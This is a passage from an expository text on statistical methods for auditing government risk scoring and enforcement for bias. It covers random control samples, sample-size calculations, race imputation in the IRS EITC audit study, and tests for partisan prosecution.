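A random control sample is a set of cases that the agency picks for scrutiny by lottery, whatever their score. Because selection doesn't depend on risk, the violation rate in each group's sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in the whole group. If the benefits agency drew 500 claims from each group, it could expect about 68 violations in group A and 103 in group B.

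The sample can also test whether the risk score is accurate. Suppose the software reports a 10% risk for group B claims whose true risk is 5%, and about 250 of the 500 group B claims in the sample have that score. If the score were right, reviewers would find about 25 violations among them, but they will find only about 12 or 13. That shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, and it would reveal that applying the same cut-off score to everyone holds group B to a stricter standard.

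Some agencies already examine cases at random. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used the US tax agency's random audits to learn how misreporting varies with income. In the Netherlands, the education minister withdrew the student-grant agency's risk profile after news that it mostly picked out students with a migration background. The agency was to check students by lottery instead, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Checking a small random sample alongside the profile could have exposed the problem years earlier.

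Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to flag parents who claimed a benefit for looking after sick children, and it also selected some of these parents at random. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were chosen at random. The agency refused to release the data, but its supervisory body provided them.

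In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men. Yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select a woman, and its hit rate was slightly lower for women. Under Gaebler and Goel's combined test, that combination would indicate a lower threshold for women. The model selected people with a foreign background about 2.5 times as often as others, but its hit rate for them was 1.2 times as high, so the combined test would be inconclusive. But the random sample shows that people with a foreign background made up a larger share of those selected than their share of the mistakes.

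Even that doesn't prove a double standard. The model selected about one application in 200, and two groups with the same average risk can have very different numbers of cases at the top of the scale. The auditor would need the scores of the people in the random sample to settle the matter, but the agency has not released them. The agency stopped using the model in 2025, during an inspection by the data protection authority. It told Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with new European AI rules, and that it now received absence data from employers (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*).

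An estimate from a random sample also depends on how the agency defines a violation. The Swedish agency used a random sample to estimate fraud, and counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraudulent without investigating whether the parent meant to cheat. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. Lighthouse Reports found that a four-day rule would have reduced the figure to just over 6%.

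Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also uses random selection alongside a model, which flags requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), officials review the flagged requests and a random sample made up, "in equal proportions", of requests that the model rated high and low risk. DWP found fraud 2.9 times as often among the flagged requests as in this sample. If "equal proportions" means equal numbers, DWP must have weighted the results. Without weighting, the high-risk half alone would give the sample half the flagged requests' fraud rate, so the ratio could be at most two.

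DWP reported that the model was 2.27 times as likely to flag non-UK nationals as UK nationals, and that officials rejected similar shares of both groups' flagged requests. It did not break down the random sample by nationality, so outsiders cannot tell whether unflagged requests from non-UK nationals were more often fraudulent than those from UK nationals.

### A lottery near the threshold

Lowering the cut-off for some randomly chosen claims, as in the trial described earlier, adds to the agency's work. To keep the number of reviews roughly the same, an agency with a cut-off of 70 could instead review every claim that scores above 75, none that score below 65, and a random half of those in between.

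This lottery tests the score near the cut-off and also creates two comparable sets of claimants, one that the agency reviewed and one that it didn't. By comparing what happened to them afterwards, the auditor can measure the burden of a review, such as how long it delayed payment or how many people gave up their claim. But the auditor can't use this design to determine each group's overall violation rate.

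### Deciding some cases without the machine

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose "prospective benchmarking". An agency that adopts an AI tool would reserve a random set of cases for officials to decide without it, and compare the results with those from cases where officials use it. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, investigators would fully investigate some cases without seeing risk scores. Engstrom and Ho knew of no serious attempt at the Commission to compare the software's flags on investment advisers' disclosures with an investigator's independent reading, particularly for disclosures the software had not flagged.

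Suppose officials at the benefits agency review 30% of group A's claims and 40% of group B's without the model, and 30% and 50% with it. Since a lottery decided which claims went through which process, the model must have caused the extra 10 percentage points. The comparison can't show whether the officials were fair to begin with. If they have always been harsher on group B, and the model has learned the same pattern from their files, the two sets of results will match. The agency can solve this problem by fully examining every reserved case, which turns the reserved set into a random control sample.

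Engstrom and Ho also worry that officials who have used the tool will learn to look for the problems it flags and overlook the ones it doesn't. They suggest including staff with long experience from before the tool arrived, though fewer will remain each year. Officials who fear for their jobs might work unusually hard on the reserved cases to make the software look bad, and those who like the software might put in less effort to make it look good. Engstrom and Ho suggest that teams review the cases, which makes it harder for one person to slant the result.

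An agency can use the proposal even when a contractor supplies the tool and keeps its workings secret, because the agency can still compare results. Engstrom and Ho doubt that agencies will adopt it voluntarily, since they have more reason to advertise successes than to look for failures, and suggest that Congress, the courts or the president could require it.

### Examining closed cases again

None of these lotteries helps if examiners treat the groups differently once they open a file. To check for that, the auditor can draw a random sample of closed cases from each group and give them to new reviewers, after someone has removed the name and other signs of group membership, the risk score and the original finding. The auditor then compares how often the new reviewers disagree with the original examiners in each group.

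In an earlier example, the unfair agency recorded 3,000 violations in group B, but 1,200 of those claimants had done nothing wrong except fail to answer a letter. If new reviewers examined a random sample of 300 of these cases, they would find no evidence of a violation in about 120. Applying that 40% error rate to all 3,000 findings lowers group B's hit rate from 60% to its true level of 36%, and the gap with group A reappears. The sample should also include cases that the agency closed without finding a violation, because examiners may have overlooked violations in the group they favour.

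Court cases, like appeals, are a poor substitute for a random sample. Erasmus Magazine reports that Dutch students won one in four of their court cases over the grant checks, and that 98% of the cases involved students with a migration background. These wins show that the inspectors made many mistakes, but not how often they were wrong about students who never went to court.

New reviewers can judge only the evidence in the file. If the first examiner sent group A a short letter and visited group B at home, group B's files will contain more evidence. Rereading the files won't remove that difference, so the auditor would have to repeat some examinations in full, at the same depth for everyone. Reviewers can also be biased even when the model's score is hidden from them. DWP does not tell its officials the score or that the model referred the request, which should stop them from deferring to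 the model. But they still review all the available information about the claimant, so any prejudice of their own can affect the decision.

### Objections to examining people at random

Random checks burden people whom the agency has no reason to suspect. Suppose the fair benefits agency draws 500 claims at random from each group. It would have reviewed about 400 of those 1,000 anyway, so the sample adds 600 reviews, 570 of them of blameless claimants. The agency's ordinary reviews already cover 5,200 blameless claimants, so the sample raises that number by about 11%. Reviewers can check payroll records first and contact claimants only if something doesn't match, but they would have to do the same for every claim in the sample.

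Random checks also recover less money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, measured this loss using US tax returns from 2006 to 2014 that the tax agency had audited at random. Because they knew the result for every return, they could simulate how an agency limited to 600 audits a year would have done under different rules for choosing returns.

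| How the simulated agency chose returns | Tax recovered | Audits that found under $200 | Bias in estimated average underpayment | Spread of the estimate between runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All at random | $12.7m | 53% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 37% | 16.4% | 9% |
| Highest predicted, with 10% at random | $41.3m | 38% | 6.1% | 8% |
| Weighted lottery | $41.5m | 38% | 0.4% | 31% |

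The weighted lottery sorts returns by predicted underpayment and draws most of its audits from the top, but gives every return some chance of selection. The agency then corrects for the unequal chances by giving more weight to returns that were less likely to come up. For the violation rate in group g, the calculation would be

estimated rate = (1 / N_g) Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ,

where N_g is the number of the group's cases in the pool, πᵢ is the chance that the agency would examine case i, and the sum covers the group's examined cases. A violation in a case with a 1-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100 violations, while one in a case with a 1-in-2 chance counts as two.

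The weighted lottery recovered 95% as much as the most profitable rule, with almost no bias. However, its estimate had about twice the spread of the purely random design's, because one surprise in a low-risk return has a very large effect. Henderson and colleagues were estimating a single national average, and estimates for separate groups would be even less stable. An auditor who mainly wants to compare groups may do better with an unweighted lottery of a few hundred cases on top of the agency's usual selection, as long as the agency records which cases the lottery chose.

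The law may forbid some random checks. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that police cannot stop a driver just to check a licence without some reason for suspicion. But the Court objected to officers' unlimited discretion over whom to stop, and suggested that questioning every driver at a roadblock might be lawful. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), it accepted that safety inspectors could obtain a warrant by showing that they had chosen a workplace under a neutral general plan. A lottery leaves officials no discretion, so it probably fits these rulings better than an inspector's hunch. Checking documents that a grantee must already keep is also easier to defend than entering a home.

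### How many cases are enough

Engstrom and Ho left open how many cases an agency should reserve. The answer depends on the size of the difference that the auditor wants to detect. To compare two groups with rates p_A and p_B, the number of cases needed from each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)².

The values of z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the auditor is willing to be wrong. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level), which makes z₁ 1.96, and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size (the power), which makes z₂ 0.84. With these values, the first factor is about 7.85.

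| Rates to tell apart | Cases needed from each group |
|---|---:|
| 0.54% and 0.81% | 14,400 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,100 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |

The difference between the rates appears squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases.

The first row could describe scrutiny rates at an agency that examines few people, and the fourth could describe hit rates. A test of scrutiny rates counts everyone in the pool, so a national agency will have 14,400 people in most groups. But only the people the agency examined count in a test of hit rates. At a scrutiny rate of 0.54%, 14,400 people provide only 78 examined cases, and 1,100 cases would require about 204,000 people. An auditor will therefore often have firm evidence of an unequal burden long before having enough cases to test for a double standard.

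An auditor can also use the formula to judge a finding of no difference. If half of the 1,047 people in the Swedish random sample were women, and about 20% of each sex had made a mistake, the sample would reliably detect only a gap in error rates of about 7 percentage points or more. Women could therefore have made mistakes somewhat more often than men without the sample showing it.

### Small groups

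Examining more cases from the majority only partly makes up for having too few from the minority. Suppose the majority's hit rate is 25% and the minority's is 20%. Even with unlimited majority cases, the auditor would need about 500 examined minority cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 200, the minority's hit rate would have to fall to about 17.5% to give the auditor the same chance.

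Many groups will have fewer cases than that. DWP told a parliamentary committee that officials had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by its model over three years. If a religious minority made 2% of those requests, it would have only about 140 cases.

The auditor can combine several years of data, at the risk of mixing different versions of the software. The agency can also draw extra cases from the small group in its lottery, but then it has to know who belongs to the group, and it subjects more of the group's blameless members to checks. If neither is possible, the auditor should at least report a range. A hit rate of 20% in 200 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 26%, which is too wide a range to show that the group's rate equals everyone else's.

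However, a very large difference can be statistically significant even in a small sample. DWP's model was 49 times as likely to flag claimants aged 66 and over as those aged 35 to 44, and officials were less than a quarter as likely to reject the older group's flagged requests. DWP urged caution because the older group made up only 0.1% of the data, but both differences were statistically significant. A better reason for caution is that these claimants are unusual, since people of that age can get the benefit only through a partner or a transfer from an older scheme.

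### Many comparisons and repeated looks

An auditor who tests enough groups will eventually find a difference by chance. Suppose the auditor compares 10 groups on four measures, which makes 40 tests. If the agency is completely fair, about two of the tests will still indicate a difference at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, here 40, so each test must reach 0.125%. The number of cases needed to distinguish a 20% hit rate from a 25% one then rises from 1,100 to about 2,300 per group. Testing fewer groups is often better than collecting the extra cases.

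The auditor should fix the groups and measures before seeing the data, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the ones that give the desired answer. In Sweden, people with a foreign background fared worse on selection rates and people with a Swedish background on hit rates, so someone who chose the measure afterwards could have argued that either group was disadvantaged. Agencies are also tempted to change measures that give unwelcome results. Engstrom and Ho recall that Sunnyvale, a Californian city that President Clinton held up as a model of well-measured government, changed the weights in its performance index when the index fell, and later abandoned the overall measure.

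A measure fixed in advance can still be a poor one. The Swedish agency later designed a fairness test that a model would fail if any group's share of the people selected was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. An auditor who notices an unexpected pattern should test it on the following year's cases before treating it as a finding.

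Repeated testing causes a similar problem. If an auditor tests the accumulated cases 10 times as new ones come in, each time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps rising with further tests. Sequential tests let the auditor check the results after every case without this increase.

Suppose long experience shows that the agency finds violations in 25% of the majority's examined cases, and the auditor wants to know promptly if group B's rate is only 20%. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each group B case:

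- If the examiner finds a violation, multiply the score by 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8.
- If the examiner finds nothing, multiply it by 0.80 / 0.75 ≈ 1.07.

The score is the probability of the results so far if the true rate is 20%, divided by their probability if it is 25%. The auditor raises the alarm when the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 25%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring continues. If the true rate is 20%, the alarm will come after about 430 cases on average.

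Years of fair treatment push the score close to zero, so if the agency adopted a double standard in the fourth year, the score would take a long time to climb back. The auditor can deal with this by resetting the score to 1 every January, accepting up to a 5% chance of a false alarm in each year.

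## Tax audits in the United States: measuring disparity without recorded race

Every test described so far requires the auditor to know each person's group, which many agencies don't record. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, doesn't ask taxpayers their race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless estimates how much more often the IRS audits Black taxpayers than others. It is probably the most complete study so far of a system that a government uses to choose whom to scrutinise.

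The team, which included IRS and Treasury economists, had about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the results of roughly 780,000 ordinary audits. They also had nearly 72,000 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random and checked almost line by line. These returns let the team avoid the selective labels problem.

Much of the study concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers and pays out even if they owe no tax. In 2014 the maximum credit was $6,143 for a claimant with three or more children and $496 for one with none. To claim for a child, a person must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year. The Dependent Database, a program that uses rules and risk scores, picks about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audits. No official reviews its choices, and it does not use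 race as an input. The IRS conducts nearly all these audits by letter, usually before it pays the refund, and generally disallows the claim if it gets no reply.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

An imputed group label is a probability of group membership estimated from other data. Elzayn and colleagues started with the share of Americans who are Black and adjusted it for each taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people:

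odds of being Black = overall odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × location ratio.

Each ratio compares how common the name or location is among Black people with how common it is among everyone else. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, so the starting odds that a taxpayer is Black are 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.136. If the taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people, the surname twice as common and the block group four times as common, the odds become 0.136 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 3.27, which is a probability of 77%.

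Multiplying the ratios assumes that first name, surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. That is probably untrue, because relatives often live near each other. The researchers therefore repeated their main analysis using location alone, and still found a large gap in audit rates.

The simplest way to use such labels is to count everyone above some probability as Black. In a sample of taxpayers whose race the researchers knew, a 50% cut-off would have missed about a third of the Black taxpayers, and about a third of those it labelled Black would not have been Black. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) warn in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that such errors can make a measured gap too large or too small.

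An auditor can instead count a taxpayer with a 77% probability of being Black as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This usually understates the gap in audit rates, because it attributes some of each group's audits to the other. In North Carolina's voter records, where many people state their race, Black voters are 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered as Democrats. McCartan and colleagues found that the weighted method gave a difference of only 24.1 points.

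### Bounding the true gap

Elzayn and colleagues calculated two estimates that, under a condition they could check, lie on either side of the true gap. Let bᵢ be the probability that person i belongs to group B, and let Dᵢ be 1 if the agency scrutinises that person. The weighted estimate is

Σ bᵢDᵢ / Σ bᵢ − Σ (1 − bᵢ)Dᵢ / Σ (1 − bᵢ).

The regression estimate is the slope of the straight line that best relates scrutiny to the probability of belonging to group B:

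Cov(D, b) / Var(b).

It projects what the scrutiny rate would be among people certain to belong to group B and among people certain not to.

Suppose the benefits agency has 10,000 claims from the north of a city and 10,000 from the south, and the auditor knows only the district each claim came from.

| District | Group B's share of claims | Group A claims reviewed | Group B claims reviewed | All claims reviewed |
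|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| North | 80% | 6% | 11% | 10% |
| South | 20% | 3% | 8% | 4% |

The agency reviews 10.4% of group B's claims and 3.6% of group A's, a gap of 6.8 points. The auditor cannot see the two middle columns of review rates. Weighting each claim by the probability that it belongs to each group gives estimated rates of 8.8% for group B and 5.2% for group A, a gap of 3.6 points. The regression estimate is 10 points, which is the six-point difference between the districts' review rates divided by the 0.6 difference in group B's share of claims. The true gap of 6.8 points lies between the two estimates.

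The weighted estimate would be exactly right if the agency treated both groups alike within each district, so that only location mattered. The regression estimate would be exactly right if the agency reviewed each group at the same rate everywhere, so that only group mattered. Here both matter, and both push group B's rate up. Let M be 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. Then, in a large sample,

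weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(D, M | b)] / Var(M)

regression estimate = true gap + E[Cov(D, b | M)] / Var(b).

The true gap lies between the two estimates if both covariances are positive. They are positive if, on average, the agency scrutinises group B more than group A among people with the same imputed probability, and scrutinises people with higher probabilities more among members of the same group. If the agency instead reviewed group A more often within each district, the true gap would be smaller than 3.6 points and fall outside the bounds. The imputed probabilities must also be accurate, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% probability belong to group B.

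To check this, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter records. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. For taxpayers who did not claim the EITC, they could not establish the sign of the covariance that the upper bound depends on. The probabilities were fairly accurate, although they seemed to understate how many EITC claimants were Black. Correcting them widened the range for all taxpayers somewhat but left a large gap.

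When the researchers weighted the North Carolina sample to resemble the country, the gap based on people's stated race was 1.28 points for all taxpayers and 2.39 points for EITC claimants, both within the national bounds. People who register to vote and can be matched by name and address may differ from other taxpayers, but tests in six more states gave similar results.

### How much more often the IRS audited Black taxpayers

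In each range below, the weighted estimate is the one that implies the smaller gap.

| Taxpayers, 2014 | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1.24–1.71% | 0.36–0.43% | 0.81–1.34 | 2.9–4.7 |
| EITC claimants | 2.99–3.73% | 0.85–1.04% | 1.95–2.89 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Everyone else | 0.40–0.47% | 0.29–0.30% | 0.10–0.18 | 1.3–1.6 |

The figures for people who didn't claim the EITC are less reliable. In North Carolina, the true gap for this group was 0.27 points, above the supposed upper bound.

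In the researchers' main calculation, more than two-thirds of the overall gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers came from different audit rates among people who claimed the EITC. Other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. About a fifth of the gap in the main calculation arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more than other people. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of EITC audits. The IRS audited 7.7% of single Black men who claimed the credit with dependants, compared with 3.5% of similar non-Black men.

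To test whether underreporting explained this difference in audit burden, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to group claimants by how much tax they had underreported. Black claimants tended to underreport more, but within each group the IRS still audited them more often than others.

That comparison doesn't prove a double standard, because the agency applies a threshold to what it knows before the audit. Two parents may overclaim the same amount, but only one may have a custody record that contradicts the claim. The IRS has more reason to audit that parent. If such records exist more often for one group, a single threshold will produce different audit rates among people who underreported by the same amount.

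### How the choice of objective changes who gets audited

Elzayn and colleagues then simulated other ways of choosing which EITC returns to audit. They ranked the randomly audited returns by different measures and selected the top 1.45% for a simulated audit, matching the IRS's actual audit rate for EITC claimants. In some simulations, they trained a model to predict what an audit would find, using much the same information as the IRS uses. In others, they ranked returns by what the audits had found, to see the effect of perfect prediction.

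| Basis for choosing returns | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate | Average underreporting per audited return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | — |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

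Looking for overclaimed credits roughly reproduced the IRS's gap, while looking for all underreported tax reversed it.

Suppose one claimant wrongly lists two children and receives $5,000 too much in credits. Another hides most of the profits of a plumbing business, receives $1,000 too much in credits and avoids $15,000 in tax. A system designed to find overclaimed credits will select the first claimant for audit before the plumber, while one designed to find all unpaid tax will select the plumber first.

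In the random audits, about 27% of Black claimants had listed a dependant they weren't entitled to claim, compared with 16% of other claimants. One likely reason is that the rules suit married couples better, and marriage is less common among Black Americans. A married person can claim a stepchild, but someone who helps to raise an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim them. But non-Black claimants were about four times as likely to be among the 1% who hid the most business income.

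The IRS keeps its selection method secret, so the simulations cannot prove that its objective caused the gap. But there is strong evidence that the objective mattered. Official documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for credits, and simulating that objective produced audit rates close to the actual ones.

It was probably not the only cause. Perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits would have produced a gap of 1.08 points, but the actual gap was 1.96. Elzayn and colleagues found that the Dependent Database's errors about who could claim a child differed by race. The birth records that the IRS uses to check family relationships were also more likely to lack the father's details when the claimant was Black. The missing details may therefore have made honest Black parents look riskier than they were.

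The researchers call this evidence suggestive, but the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) is more definite. It states that the algorithm selected Black taxpayers more often "even though there was no difference in underlying risk". If so, the IRS in effect applied a double standard, although its software never used race.

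Neither the objective nor the lack of race records shows that anyone meant to target Black taxpayers. Daniel Ho, one of the study's senior authors, told Stanford HAI that the disparity was unlikely to be intentional. The high audit rate for EITC claimants dates to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration kept the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement. Later reports of large overpayments led Congress and government watchdogs to press for more audits.

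The IRS also had practical reasons to focus on credits. Auditing an EITC return cost about $23 without substantial business income and about $370 with it. Checking a claim before paying it also avoids having to recover the money later.

But Congress did not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax, so officials had a choice. Like the minister who decides which violations an agency looks for, they could have used that choice to burden a group, and the audit rates alone cannot rule this out.

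### The effect of the objective on rich and poor

The model's objective also affects fairness between income groups. In their simulations, Black and colleagues compared models that predicted whether a taxpayer had underreported by at least $200 with models that predicted the amount underreported. Each model selected the same number of returns and could take them from any income level.

A flexible model that predicted only whether a taxpayer had misreported was usually right, with just 3.5% of its audits finding less than $200. But it selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes, and its audits found about $3 billion a year. When the same type of model predicted the amount misreported, its audits found about $10 billion a year and shifted towards the rich. A more accurate model can therefore make the distribution of audits worse if it predicts the wrong outcome.

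Black and colleagues also tried keeping the yes-or-no prediction and adding fairness rules during training. Requiring the model to catch the same share of misreporters at every income level cut the tax found to $0.7 billion and still left the richest taxpayers with too few audits. Targeting large amounts instead worked much better, but 23% of those audits found less than $200, so raising the extra money meant auditing more people who had done little or nothing wrong.

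That drawback did not appear among EITC claimants in the later study. About 90% of the returns chosen for predicted total underreporting contained some underreporting, compared with 89% of those chosen for predicted credit overclaims.

Cost matters in both studies. Black and colleagues found that choosing audits purely for their return on investment would concentrate them almost entirely on people with lower incomes, because auditing them by letter is so cheap. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that pursuing total underreporting among EITC claimants would raise auditing costs nearly tenfold, but would bring in far more extra tax than it cost. An agency short of trained examiners may be unable to make that change quickly, even if it would pay for itself.

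### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own early research supported the main finding. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) promised substantially fewer letter audits of people who claimed the EITC and certain other credits. The agency had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children lived, and planned to test two other ways of selecting returns.

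Both tests use machine learning. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), describes one model that would be an alternative to the Dependent Database and another that looks for doubtful business expenses. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and filled in many missing parental records, though fathers' details were still missing more often for Black and Hispanic families.

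TIGTA confirmed that the IRS had greatly reduced EITC audits, but criticised it for not setting a measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The choice of measure matters because if the IRS halved its EITC audits without changing how it selected them, the lower estimate of the gap would fall from 1.95 percentage points to just under 1, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to face an audit.

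The IRS also blamed dishonest tax preparers who encourage clients to overclaim. It estimated that Black taxpayers made up 26% of the EITC claimants who used high-risk preparers, compared with 20% of all EITC claimants. The Treasury's advisory committee could not verify that these preparers contributed to the gap. Even if they did, the difference seems too small to explain why Black claimants received 43% of the audits. Elzayn and colleagues also found no sign that the use of preparers was an important cause.

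Since then, cuts at the IRS have reduced audits of all kinds. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports that new audits of individuals fell by 30% in a year. But the agency is still under pressure to look for overclaimed credits. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that the share of refundable-credit payments that were improper rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that audits were still concentrated on the richest and poorest taxpayers in September 2026. Officials have said that AI could help the agency find audit targets with fewer staff, but The Accountant reports that they have not published a comprehensive plan. If a new system has the old objective, better predictions alone won't remove the racial gap, because even a system that predicted overclaimed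 credits perfectly would select Black claimants almost twice as often as others.

### Imputing religion or party

An auditor could try to use names and addresses to test for religious or political disparities too, but the labels would often be weaker. The lower bound divided by the upper bound is

Var(b) / [b̄(1 − b̄)],

where b̄ is the average probability. This is 1 when the labels are certain and close to 0 when they say almost nothing. It was 0.60 in the tax study, and 0.40 when the researchers used location alone.

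Suppose 2% of taxpayers belong to a religious minority. Suppose also that the auditor can use names to identify a group, also 2% of taxpayers, whose members each have a 50% chance of belonging to the minority, while everyone else has a chance of about 1%. The ratio is then 0.24, so the upper bound is about four times the lower one. To check that the bounds hold, the auditor would also need a sample of people whose religion is known, and the US census does not ask about religion.

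Party is easier to check in places where voter records include it. But party and race are closely related, so a gap between people with different imputed parties might really be a gap between races, or between rich and poor neighbourhoods. An auditor should be especially careful about treating such a gap as evidence of political targeting.

McCartan and colleagues' method gives a single estimate instead of a range. It put the gap in Democratic registration at 48.5 points, much closer to the true 54.6. The method assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. That may be reasonable for party registration, but it fails if the surname itself influences an official or a language model, which an auditor of selective enforcement may be looking for. The bounds can still hold if this influence makes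 people with names typical of group B more likely to face scrutiny, because it pushes the regression estimate further above the true gap.

Once race labels exist, an official could misuse them to choose whom to audit. Werfel wrote that the IRS had used its race probabilities only to study past audits and would never use them to select individual taxpayers. The Treasury economists who matched tax and voter records for the study worked in a separate, secure environment, excluded information on voting and party, and gave the other researchers only anonymised results.

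Such promises depend on officials keeping them. Williamson and Chen argue in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (2026) that protections for taxpayers' privacy have eroded since 2025 and that tax administration is becoming politicised. The Treasury's advisory committee wants the IRS to collect race data so that it can measure disparities properly. This would remove much of the uncertainty in the estimates, but it would also give a hostile administration a far more accurate list of taxpayers by race than it could infer from names and addresses.

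Refusing to store imputed race labels gives taxpayers only limited protection, because a tax agency already has their names and addresses and the software for imputing race is freely available. Records matched to voter files are more dangerous, since they can contain a person's stated race or registered party. A separate statistical office could do the matching, release only totals for each group and then destroy the matched file. Whoever is checking for disparity would still get the audit rates, and the officials who choose whom to audit would never have the labels.

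## Testing for political targeting

Political targeting is harder to detect than a racial disparity in tax audits. A government can frighten a whole movement by investigating a few of its best-known organisations, so the auditor may have very few cases to count. Suppose a tax agency opens four investigations of advocacy groups, and all four groups lean left. If half the groups in the eligible pool lean left, random selection would produce that result about 6% of the time. So even a completely one-sided set of cases would not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the auditor would have no more cases to collect.

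Agencies seldom record anyone's politics, and true violation rates may differ between political camps. A party that governs most large cities has more officials whom someone might want to bribe, and a group founded to influence an election is more likely to exceed the campaigning limits for tax-exempt organisations.

Enforcement priorities also change lawfully after elections. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation's Support of Other Federal Agency Task Forces* (2026) reports that IRS criminal investigators spent more than 353,000 hours between May 2025 and March 2026 supporting task forces on immigration and on crime in Washington and Memphis. They could have completed about 313 tax investigations in that time, although the number they opened did not fall noticeably. By reassigning investigators, a new government can change who faces investigation without lowering the threshold for any group.

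Researchers have learned most from federal corruption cases against state and local officials, because the defendants' party is often public knowledge. The US attorneys who lead these prosecutions are presidential appointees with wide discretion over whom to charge, and they often hope for a judgeship or elected office afterwards.

### Weaker cases and shorter sentences

Gordon (2009), in *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions*, applies the logic of the outcome test, with the length of the sentence in place of the hit rate. In simplified form, let s be the seriousness of a case, measured by the sentence it is likely to bring, and c the least serious case worth an unbiased prosecutor's time. Let b be the political gain from charging an opponent, in the same units. The prosecutor then charges

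an ally if s > c, and an opponent if s > c − b.

If b is positive, the prosecutor will charge opponents in some weak cases that would not be worth bringing against allies. Those cases lower the average sentence of charged opponents. Gordon found this pattern under both the Clinton and the George W. Bush Justice Departments.

He also found evidence that the results may understate the bias under Bush and overstate it under Clinton. This could happen if, for example, Democrats' cases tended to bring longer sentences regardless of who was president. Suppose fair prosecutors would obtain average sentences of 30 months for Democrats and 24 for Republicans, and bias lowers the average for the president's opponents by 8 months. Under Bush, Democrats would average 22 months and Republicans 24, a gap of 2 months. Under Clinton, Republicans would average 16 months and Democrats 30, a gap of 14. Comparing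 each party's average sentence when it held the presidency with its average when it didn't would give the correct figure of 8 months, as long as nothing else about its cases had changed.

Nyhan and Rehavi (2018), in *Tipping the Scales?*, argue that a defendant's sentence is a poor measure of how strong the case was, because prosecutors influence it through plea bargains. In their data, allies of the president received longer sentences than opponents, but both groups faced charges of similar severity. The difference seemed to come from plea bargaining, where prosecutors were less likely to recommend a reduced sentence for allies, perhaps because they feared looking lenient.

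To check whether the allies' crimes were worse, Nyhan and Rehavi used *U.S. v. Booker*, a 2005 Supreme Court ruling that gave judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines. If the allies had committed worse crimes, judges should have kept giving them longer sentences after the ruling, but the gap disappeared.

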